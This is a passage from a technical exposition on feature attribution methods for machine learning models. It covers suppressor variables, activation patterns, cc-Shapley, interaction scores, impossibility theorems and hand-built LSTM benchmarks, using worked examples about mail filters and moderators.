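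Only the methods in the last two rows give the department a score of zero, and both use the distribution of the data as well as the model. The related feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) also gives zero, because it takes the standard deviation of the averages in the second-to-last row. Shapley values can give zero if they divide up the share of the target's variance that one fixed model explains. They give the suppressor a nonzero score if the analyst instead fits a new model to each subset of features.

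The squared-error rows show that removing the department makes the filter worse. A test that deletes features and measures the model's performance would therefore count the department as important, and an attribution method that gave it zero would score lower on that test.

### A decoder's weights and the signal's pattern

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple case in which one channel picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving both equally large weights, so a map of the weights would place the brain signal at both channels.

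Haufe and colleagues distinguish two directions of modelling. A backward model, or decoder, estimates the hidden signal from the measurements, $\hat{s} = w^\top x$. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the measurements:

$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon$$

The signal's activation pattern, the vector $a$, shows which channels contain the signal and how strongly. A surgeon needs this pattern to decide where to cut. A brain–computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate depends instead on the decoder, which works better when it includes the heartbeat channel.

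For a linear decoder, one can compute the pattern from the weights. Split each feature into a part that is proportional to the decoder's output and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, so that $x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$ removes the remainder:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s}) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})$$

Since $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the left side is also $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

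$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

In the filter, $x_1$ has a variance of 5, $x_2$ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The output has a variance of 1, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are the coefficients of $z$ in the equations for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The department gets zero because its covariance with $x_1$ cancels its own variance.

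In another of their examples, the decoder's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and the pattern is again proportional to $(1, 0)$. The uninformative channel has the larger weight, which is positive, so we can't identify the channel as a suppressor from the size or sign of its weight.

However, the pattern doesn't describe what a model uses. Suppose each message also has a hidden header $x_3$ that always equals $z$, and the filter gives it zero weight. The header's covariance with the output is still 1, so the correction scores it as highly as the urgency of the message. The correction also gives every message the same scores.

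### Evidence from simulated data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested feature attribution methods on images of 8 × 8 pixels. They placed a signal that depended on the image's class in the two left corners and a distractor unrelated to the class in the two upper corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and checked whether each method gave higher scores to the pixels that contained the signal. Their measure ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking).

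LIME and two methods that shuffle features levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while FIRM, the pattern and its extensions to neural networks approached 1 when the signal was strong. The shuffling methods and LRP gave much higher scores to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

These results show how far each method is from locating the signal. They don't show which method best describes the classifier, because the correct answers came from the data and would have been the same for any classifier. The pattern also had an advantage because it estimates the quantity the researchers used to define the correct answers. For single images, the maps from the neural-network versions barely resembled the images they were meant to explain and closely matched the dataset's average map. This is a serious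 drawback for an analyst who wants to know why a model flagged a particular message.

It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without a signal sometimes ranked above electrodes with one when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. Electrodes without a signal seldom reached the top ten.

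That is reassuring, but the noise came from a single patient, and the researchers did not vary its correlation across electrodes. The result may also depend on the classifiers. In Wilming and colleagues' formula, the suppressor's relative weight depends on the correlation and the ratio of the noise levels, so reducing all the noise by the same factor would not change that weight. But one of the classifiers in the brain study was a support vector machine, which is trained to make the gap between the classes wide, so cancelling noise matters less when the signal already separates them.

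### Should a suppressor get a score?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that it should not, at least if people are going to use the scores to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose where to intervene. They require a method to have the *statistical association property*: if it scores a feature as important, that feature must be statistically associated with the target. In symbols, for a feature $x_j$ and a target $y$,

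$$x_j \text{ scored as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

They propose this as a necessary but not sufficient condition. The "external sender" banner from the earlier example would meet it because the banner is more common on thieves' mail, even though it is only a proxy.

The argument depends on how people read heatmaps. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may subtract the part of blood pressure that age explains. A doctor who sees a high score for age could easily conclude that older patients are at greater risk or, knowing they aren't, reject a sound model.

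A natural reply is that the model does use age, and that an explanation of the model should include it. The filter also uses $x_2$, in the sense that changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. Wilming and colleagues themselves describe this standard as importance for the model's decision, and note that the important features of a linear model are then those with nonzero weights. They think most attribution methods aim for this standard, whether or not their designers say so.

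No attribution method can satisfy both standards. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan required integrated gradients to satisfy an axiom called sensitivity, under which a feature must get a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The thief's message $(3, 2)$ and the baseline $(3, 0)$ differ only in the department, and their outputs are 1 and 3, so the department must get a non-zero score under sensitivity. The statistical association property rules out a non-zero score for the department.

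Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. They argue that the output of a model like this filter is statistically independent of $x_2$, and that intervening on $x_2$ would not change it. The second claim holds only for some interventions. If an employee moves to a more frantic department and adopts its tone, both numbers rise together and the output stays the same, but if someone edits only the signature, the output changes.

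The second kind of change matters a great deal for security. A thief who keeps the urgency at 3 but signs as a department with an average of 4 lowers the output to −1 and gets past the filter. An explanation that gave the department a score of zero would hide this weakness from the filter's developers. Developers also need scores for what the model uses so they can predict the effect of an edit or find features to drop from the model.

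A score that requires association is better for finding the signs of theft, because an investigator using it would look at the tone of the message rather than the purchasing department. For some decisions, neither standard is enough. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or to remove a sex difference from another measure so that its output does not depend on sex. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from scores for use alone, and would need to know how sex relates to the other features and to performance.

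Scoring $x_2$ is faithful to the filter, as the defenders argue, but the critics are right that the score is no evidence about $z$. Not every score on an uninformative feature can be explained by the model's use of that feature, however. Haufe and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which attribution methods favoured visually striking parts of images even when those parts had been absent from training.

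### cc-Shapley

One way to avoid scoring suppressors is to relate each feature to the target separately. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that this misses the information features provide in combination. Their example is the product of two fair coins coded 0 and 1. It doesn't quite work, because a 0 on either coin is enough to make the product 0, but it does work if the coins are coded −1 and 1. Their method still considers features in combination but changes how the other features enter the calculation.

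They start from a version of Shapley values that explains the target $Y$ itself instead of a model's output. The contribution of a feature $X_j$ in the context of a set $S$ of other features is

$$I_S(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, S] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

In cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, this becomes

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

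$do(S)$ means setting the features in $S$ from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The method then averages these contributions over all contexts with the standard Shapley weights.

In the filter example, the urgency of a message is a *collider*, an effect of both the sender's aim and the department's tone. Observing an urgency of 3 makes these two causes informative about each other. If the department's average is 2, the sender must be a thief, and if it is 4, the sender must be honest. Someone who sets the urgency to 3 by hand learns nothing about either cause. In that context the department contributes nothing, so its score falls from 0.18 to 0, while the urgency keeps its 0.82. The scores add up to 0.82 instead of 1, so the method is no longer complete. Martin and Haufe accept this because the correction works by treating a feature differently from its context.

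The score of 0.82 also depends on the assumption that the department's tone influences the tone of the message. If some unseen factor affected both instead, setting the department's average by hand would no longer help to interpret the urgency, and the urgency would score 0.64. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so an analyst has to know the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects more than one of these variables.

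In the main example from Martin and Haufe, a simulated patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Breakfast raises glucose but has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values associate a large breakfast with a lower chance of diabetes because breakfast is another possible explanation for high glucose. The cc-Shapley value of breakfast is zero. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made it look protective, while cc-Shapley values correctly linked it to higher risk.

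They also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a target. Where one feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed another feature's apparent effect on the target, while setting it by intervention did not. For this test, an algorithm recovered the causal graph from the data, which is possible for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed.

The only test based on real measurements used protein concentrations and a causal graph from earlier research. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores. Martin and Haufe also computed the values on data sampled from a causal model fitted to the measurements, so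 any errors in that model would carry over to the values.

The method would be hard to apply to messages. It requires fitting two models for each feature in each context, and each extra feature doubles the number of contexts. It also assumes that a variable means the same thing throughout the data. Martin and Haufe note that pixels in an image don't meet this condition, and the tenth word of a message doesn't either.

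The cc-Shapley values also would not show what a particular filter had learned, because the calculation does not use the filter. If one filter subtracts the department's average and another, trained on the same mail, ignores the department, their cc-Shapley values would be identical.

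## Properties that no single feature carries

Payment requests and notices that a supplier has changed banks are both ordinary in business mail, but a message that contains both may well be fraudulent. If a filter flags only the combination, neither feature indicates fraud by itself, and an attribution method has to divide their joint effect between them.

### Both cues, either cue, or exactly one

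Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. A filter can combine the two cues in several ways:

- AND, $f = ab$: the filter needs both cues, like the payment request and the change of bank.
- OR, $f = a + b - ab$: either cue is enough, like "password" and "passcode" in the earlier example.
- XOR, $f = a + b - 2ab$: the filter flags a message that has exactly one of the cues. A check for impersonation could work this way, with $a$ for the display name "Payroll" and $b$ for the payroll office's real address. One without the other is suspicious, but both together are normal.

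With both cues present and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each cue gets the following score:

| Rule | Output | Saliency | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients moves both cues from 0 to 1 together. When both cues equal $\alpha$, the slope for each is $\alpha$ under AND, $1 - \alpha$ under OR and $1 - 2\alpha$ under XOR. Averaged over the path, these slopes are ½, ½ and 0. Shapley values average each cue's contribution over the two orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue adds 0 and the second adds 1 under AND, and the reverse holds under OR. Under XOR, the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1.

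Integrated gradients and Shapley values give two interchangeable cues the same attributions whether both are needed or either suffices. Any other complete method that treats interchangeable cues alike would do the same, because it must divide a total of 1 equally between them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

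Occlusion distinguishes AND from OR, but it misses repeated cues. Suppose a user states a plan to poison a neighbour's dog in ten messages, and one statement is enough for the model to flag the conversation. Deleting any one statement doesn't change the output, so all ten score zero. A model that flags every conversation would produce the same zeros. Shapley values give each statement 0.1, which shows that the statements matter, but a reader might mistake ten low scores for ten weak pieces of evidence.

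The values in the saliency column are less reliable than they look, because the slope for a word depends on how the model behaves at values between 0 and 1, which no real message contains. For example, a network that computes $\sigma(20(a + b - 1.5))$ makes the same decisions as AND, with outputs within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, but its saliency at $(1, 1)$ is 0.0009 instead of 1.

Redundant cues also make attribution scores unstable from one trained model to the next. If "password" and "login" nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a filter that relies on "password", and another an equally accurate filter that relies on "login". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of collinear features (those so closely correlated that one nearly determines another) can be faithful, complete and stable across such models. It proposes combining attributions from many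 models and leaving some features unranked. That makes sense for someone studying phishing, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what one particular filter uses.

### Words that decide which cue counts

Sometimes one word settles how to read all the others. A moderator might ask a language model whether the customer in a support chat made a threat, or whether the agent did. Let $s = 1$ if the question names the customer and $s = 0$ if it names the agent. Let $a$ and $b$ record whether the customer and the agent made threats. A model that answers correctly computes

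$$f = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

In one chat the customer and the agent both made threats, and the moderator asked about the customer, so the input is $(s, a, b) = (1, 1, 1)$ and the answer is yes. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 0 to the word "customer" and ½ to each threat.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the agent's threat half the credit, although the question wasn't about the agent and deleting that threat would leave the answer unchanged. This happens because integrated gradients passes through points where $s$ is below 1, and Shapley values include inputs where $s$ is 0. Occlusion and saliency do better, giving 1 to the customer's threat and 0 to the agent's. But they also give 0 to "customer", since the answer would have been yes for either person.

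If the agent had made no threat, occlusion would have given the word a score of 1 and integrated gradients would have given it ½. These methods therefore credit a word that selects between readings only when the readings lead to different outputs, even though the model relies on the word in the same way in both cases.

Framing words in requests to a chatbot can play this role. In "Translate 'send me your password' into French", the first word determines whether the rest is a demand or a text to translate. Let $s$ and $b$ indicate the presence of "translate" and the demand, and let the model's theft score be $f = (1 - s)\,b$, which is 0 for this message. Occlusion gives "translate" −1 and the demand 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give them −½ and ½, so the heatmap shows the demand as evidence of theft even though the model classified the message as harmless. These scores are correct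 in the sense that the demand alone would have raised the output, but they are a poor guide to how the model processed the full message.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) study a related case, which they call *switch features*. A switch feature matters only through the range its value falls in. It may determine the output itself or determine which other features do. In their example, coffee and hot chocolate sales determine a café's profit below 20°C, while coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales determine it at higher temperatures.

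One experiment tested SHAP and LIME on data with 11 random features, where the sign of the last feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. Each method selected five features for each data point and was scored on the percentage of relevant features it found. On three such tasks, SHAP found 72% to 74% and LIME found 50% to 54%. Selecting five features at random would find 45% on average. On a task with no switch, where the label depended on a sum of squares of four features, SHAP found 95% and LIME found 100%.

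A task where the label depended on the product of two features was also hard. This is close to a continuous XOR, since the label depends on whether the two features have the same sign. SHAP found 64% of the relevant features, while LIME found 19%, about the same as random selection (18%). These tests compare the attribution scores with the formula behind the labels, so some of the errors could come from the model having learned the formula imperfectly.

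### Cues that consist in something missing

A company's payroll office might always greet employees by name. A message from "Payroll" that doesn't is then suspicious because the name is missing. If $g$ is 1 when a message greets the employee by name and 0 when it doesn't, the filter computes $f = 1 - g$, so the suspicious message gets $f = 1$.

If the baseline is also zero, the feature doesn't differ from it, so gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all give the feature a score of zero. Signed saliency gives −1, which correctly indicates that adding the greeting would lower the output. SHAP can give the missing greeting a nonzero score if the analyst compares the message with real payroll mail instead of an empty message. If 90% of the background messages greet the employee by name, their average output is 0.1, and SHAP assigns the missing greeting $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

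That works when the greeting has its own column in a table, but a heatmap over the words of a message can't colour a missing word. A complete method that compares the message with typical mail would have to assign the 0.9 to words that are present. An analyst would see "Hello" marked as suspicious, with nothing to show that the problem was the missing name after it.

Absence is easier to mark in images than in text, because a method can mark blank pixels. Ellinson and colleagues compared five methods on handwritten 3s and 8s. The arcs on the left side of the digit indicate an 8 when they are present and a 3 when they are absent. Only their own method and REAL-x consistently marked those places on both digits. SHAP's marks varied less from one drawing to another, and LIME missed the important patches. The comparison relies on looking at example images, since nobody knows exactly which pixels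 the classifiers used.

Methods that blank out features have a further problem, because a model can learn to infer information from the blank itself. INVASE and L2X, two methods from the experiments with switch features, jointly train a selector network, which picks features, and a predictor network, which receives only those features and zeros in place of the rest. When only the sign of a switch feature matters, the selector can learn to blank the feature whenever it is positive. The predictor then infers from the zero that the value was positive, and predicts just as well. INVASE identified the switch as important in only about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected features with random values from each feature's own distribution, which are much harder to use as a code. Their method's median accuracy on the switch was 100%.

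### Scores for pairs and groups

One number per feature can't record that two features act together, so several researchers have added numbers for pairs. The basic quantity is a difference between four runs of the model:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two features is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero when the effects add up, positive when the pair does more than the two features do separately, and negative when they overlap or cancel. With more than two features, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over every combination of the other features being present or absent.

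Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, applies integrated gradients to its own scores. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

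What remains of feature $i$'s original score after subtracting its pair scores is its main effect. All the main effects and pair scores together add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the three rules, the results are:

| Rule | Shapley interaction | Integrated Hessians: main effect of each cue | Integrated Hessians: pair ($\Gamma_{ab} + \Gamma_{ba}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| OR | −1 | ¾ | −½ |
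| XOR | −2 | ½ | −1 |

Both methods separate AND from OR by the sign of the pair's interaction. They also recover the switch. In the moderator's question, "customer" has a Shapley interaction of +1 with the customer's threat and −1 with the agent's. These cancel in the word's single-feature score, which is zero. The main effects need more careful interpretation, because Integrated Hessians gives each cue a main effect of ¼ under AND, although neither cue does anything alone.

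Pair scores can show why two models disagree about a sentence. Janizek and colleagues gave "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on a large amount of text, rated it positive, and a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative, each with 98% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, DistilBERT had a strong positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny".

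But pairwise interactions are not enough when a property depends on three features at once. For example, a filter might return 1 when an odd number of three cues is present. On a message with all three, each cue has a Shapley value of ⅓. The four-run difference for any pair is −2 when the third cue is absent and +2 when it is present, so every pairwise Shapley interaction averages to zero. A filter that averaged the three cues would have the same Shapley values and pairwise interactions.

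Computing time is the other obstacle. A message of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words and over 20 million triples. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a rough version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians scales better because graphics processors can compute second derivatives in parallel. But networks built from ReLU units have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the user first has to replace those units with a smooth approximation. This doesn't require retraining, but the explanation then applies to a slightly different network.

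Scores for whole groups of features keep the list shorter. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, point out that the strength of an interaction is not the same as its contribution to the output. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction, because the second insult lowers the rating less than it would alone, yet the pair is plainly negative evidence. They therefore use the four-run difference only to find groups, and score a group by inserting it into an otherwise empty input:

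$$\phi(I) = f(x_I, x'_{\bar I}) - f(x')$$

Their search squares the difference before averaging it, so the +2 and −2 in the three-cue example would not cancel. It checks each pair in only two contexts, the full message and the empty one, and merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features.

The group score leaves out the surrounding words by design, which is a drawback for latent properties. In "not very bad", the group "very bad" gets the score it would have without "not". If the search does include the framing word, and that word interacts with everything else, the group may grow into the whole message. Its score then shows only that the message as a whole raised the output.

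You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, show how much is at stake in the choice between features and groups. They study networks that compute their output as a sum of such scores. For every subset of the features, they insert the subset into an empty input and compare the change in output with the sum of the subset's scores. Under AND, the errors over all subsets add up to

$$|\phi_a| + |\phi_b| + |1 - \phi_a - \phi_b| \;\geq\; 1$$

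so no choice of two numbers gets rid of the error. For longer products, You and colleagues find that the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features. With groups it can fall to zero. AND needs one group, the pair, with a score of 1. OR needs three, with 1 for each cue and −1 for the pair. A polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. (They blame correlated features for the error, but the proof uses only the fact that features act jointly.) The difficulty is finding the right groups in a message whose rule nobody knows.

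### Networks that learned logical rules

These calculations use formulas, and a trained network may behave differently. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets built from AND, OR and XOR rules, each with some irrelevant features added. They compared 14 attribution methods, concentrating on networks that classified every test input correctly. They counted a method as failing on an input if it scored at least one feature needed for the decision below an irrelevant one.

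Averaged over the two classes, integrated gradients failed on 26% of inputs, the lowest rate. KernelSHAP failed on 45%, and a version of LRP for transformers on 53%. All the methods had trouble with rules that included XOR. No method was reliable in any of the settings, including those with only AND or only OR.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested whether scores for pairs of input values preserve more information than scores for single values. They averaged the scores for each value or pair over the dataset and used the averages as weights to predict the network's output. With KernelSHAP, the predictions were right 51% of the time from single values and 67% from pairs, compared with 50% and 63% for integrated gradients. They conclude that a simple explanation of XOR over $n$ inputs needs scores of order $n$, as the three-cue example would suggest.

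It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the attribution methods. Even if a network always gives the right answer, irrelevant inputs may still change its output slightly, for example from 0.97 to 0.99, and a faithful method should give those inputs a nonzero score. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this problem and suspect it explains why SHAP failed even on simple rules. Networks built by hand, for example to detect a subsequence, avoid the problem because their mechanism is known exactly.

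They think XOR is rare in practice. A picture of a dog seldom stops being one because a cat is also in it. That is plausible for recognising objects but much less so for reading intent, where negation, quotation or a mismatched name can reverse the meaning of another cue.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. They call a method linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

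An analyst has the attribution scores for an input $x$ and wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ changes slightly, by at most $\delta$. Perhaps the output rises with the feature, or perhaps it falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature is continuous, and the baseline includes some values of it outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$.
2. The analyst knows only that the model belongs to a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near $x_j$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

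The analyst may use any rule for turning scores into a verdict, including one that involves chance. Its *specificity* is the probability of the correct verdict when the model has the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* is the probability of the correct verdict when the model has the second, each taken for the worst model of that kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

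Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" to mean ignoring the scores and announcing the second behaviour with probability $\tau$. This gives a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than such guessing. This doesn't imply that conclusions drawn from heatmaps are right half the time.

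Three small filters show how the proof works. Each sees only how urgent a message sounds, $u$:

$$f_1(u) = u, \qquad f_2(u) = \min(1.25u,\, 1), \qquad f_3(u) = \min(1.5u,\, 2 - u)$$

All three filters return 0 at the baseline $u = 0$ and 1 at $u = 1$, so every complete method gives urgency a score of 1 in each. Yet between 0.8 and 1.2, the first filter's output rises with urgency, the second's stays flat and the third's falls. An analyst might conclude from the score that a slightly calmer message would have produced a lower output, but this is true only for the first filter.

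The general proof does the same for any behaviour and any score. Take a model that depends on feature $j$ alone through a function $h$. Linearity and completeness fix its score at

$$\phi_j = h(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[h(X_j)]$$

where $X_j$ follows the baseline. The behaviour near $x_j$ pins down $h$ only there. Farther away one can bend $h$ up or down until its average over the baseline gives whatever score one likes. Two models with opposite behaviour near $x$ can then have the same score, and no rule that sees only the score can separate them.

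A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem doesn't directly cover words, because they have no nearby values, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The AND and OR rules show the same limit with only two cues. Each cue scores ½ under both rules, so no method based on those scores can predict better than chance whether deleting one cue would change the output.

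### Does the theorem matter for real models?

A user of SHAP could fairly object that the theorem describes a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the model. The theorem allows any model in a rich class, including ones that behave oddly between the baseline and the input, while training on real data may favour smoother functions. If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour exactly.

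Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first is a calculation for the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $n \geq 2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where $X^n$ averages between ½ and 1, they report that the score has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the models. The printed result omits a necessary condition, that the baseline values themselves average zero. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of models. The reply therefore holds for a baseline spread widely around zero, but wrong signs can be rare when the baseline is close to the input.

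The second reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks, chose 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed much. They then tried to predict these results from attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

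The experiment is good evidence that the problem affects ordinary trained networks. However, the test suits local methods, because its questions concern changes of at most 10%, whereas integrated gradients and SHAP compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. The features in the image tests were single pixels, and a small change to one pixel hardly affects any classifier. The experiment shows that people should not use SHAP to predict small edits, but it doesn't show that SHAP fails at the comparison it was designed to make.

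The gradient also can't reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to edits of a fixed size. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. This holds for any single model, but how small the changes must be depends on the model. For example, a filter can be flat at $x$ and rise steeply just beyond it.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely how an explanation's informativeness depends on the class of models the analyst considers possible. Some models in that class match the observed prediction, and some of those would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this second set is less complex than the first, as measured by how well its members could fit random labels. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions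 in general, but they are if the analyst knows that slopes and curvature are small. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is for shallow ones.

The objection is right that simpler models make the scores usable, but someone has to establish that the model is simple in the required way. A bank can do this for a shallow decision tree, but it is far harder for a large language model that judges intent, which is where people most want an explanation. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties or supply explanations that hold throughout a region around the input. They doubt that present methods satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without one of these measures.

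### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the effect to be detected is at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$, they give the chance of detecting it in $n$ runs as

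$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each run has a 40% chance of success, and five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that may act jointly, a run succeeds only if all ten values are right, so its chance of success is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

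Whole words take fewer runs to test because each has only two states. Four runs are enough to distinguish AND, OR and XOR. Eight are enough to recover the complete rule behind the moderator's question, including the role of the word "customer". Testing ten suspected cues takes 1,024 runs, and testing 20 takes about a million, so the analyst needs a short list. A heatmap can help to make one, but it may leave out the word that determined how the model processed the rest.

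## Tests with a known mechanism or a planted cue

When a heatmap highlights an odd word, an analyst can't tell whether the model relies on that word or the attribution method has made a mistake. Several researchers have therefore built or trained models whose decision mechanism they know in advance. If a heatmap contradicts that mechanism, the attribution method is at fault.

The argument is only as strong as the researcher's knowledge of the mechanism. The researcher must also decide what a correct heatmap would look like, which can be unclear even for a rule as simple as OR.

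### Networks that keep a count, a state or a stack

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four networks by hand. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Hao's networks solve three tasks without error:

- *Counting.* Does a string contain more as than bs? The memory holds a counter that goes up with each a and down with each b.
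- *Subsequences.* Does a string contain an a with a b somewhere after it, or the same for b and c, c and d, or d and c? One network uses seven counters. Another imitates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.
- *Brackets.* Which closing bracket must come next? After "[([]" the answer is ")". The network keeps a stack of unclosed brackets and answers from the top one.

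In all three tasks, the output depends on a property that no single symbol encodes and that the network has to compute as it processes the input.

The string "aacb" contains the subsequence "ab" twice, once for each "a", and none of the other subsequences. Hao therefore expected nonzero scores for both "a"s and the "b", and zero for the "c".

The counter network counts the *b*s that come after an *a*, and this string has one. Removing the *b* lowers the count to zero, so occlusion gives the *b* a positive score. Removing either *a* leaves the count at one, because the *b* still follows the other *a*, so occlusion gives both *a*s a score of zero.

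In the automaton network, occlusion replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros, which happens to reset the automaton to its starting state. Occluding the c in "aacb" therefore erases the effect of both a's, and the answer changes because only the b is left to process. The c gets a nonzero score even though "aab" and "aacb" have the same answer. The first a gets a score of zero because "acb" still contains "ab".

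Hao also removed the highest-scoring symbol from each of 100 random strings, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until none of the subsequences was left. A good method should require few removals. The table shows which symbols of "aacb" each method marked and the average share of a string that Hao had to remove.

| Method | Marked in "aacb", counter network | Share removed | Marked in "aacb", automaton network | Share removed |
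|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | 61.8% | second a, c, b | 52.6% |
| Saliency | mostly later symbols | 97.8% | b | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | b | 65.7% | b | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | both as, b | 47.5% | no clear pattern | 94.9% |
| LRP | b | 64.3% | b | 96.0% |
| Random order | | 96.1% | | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | | 42.7% | | 42.7% |

Both networks give the same answer for every string, yet integrated gradients produces a nearly optimal order for one and a nearly random order for the other. An analyst who knew only a network's answers, and not how it stores information about earlier input, couldn't tell which result to expect.

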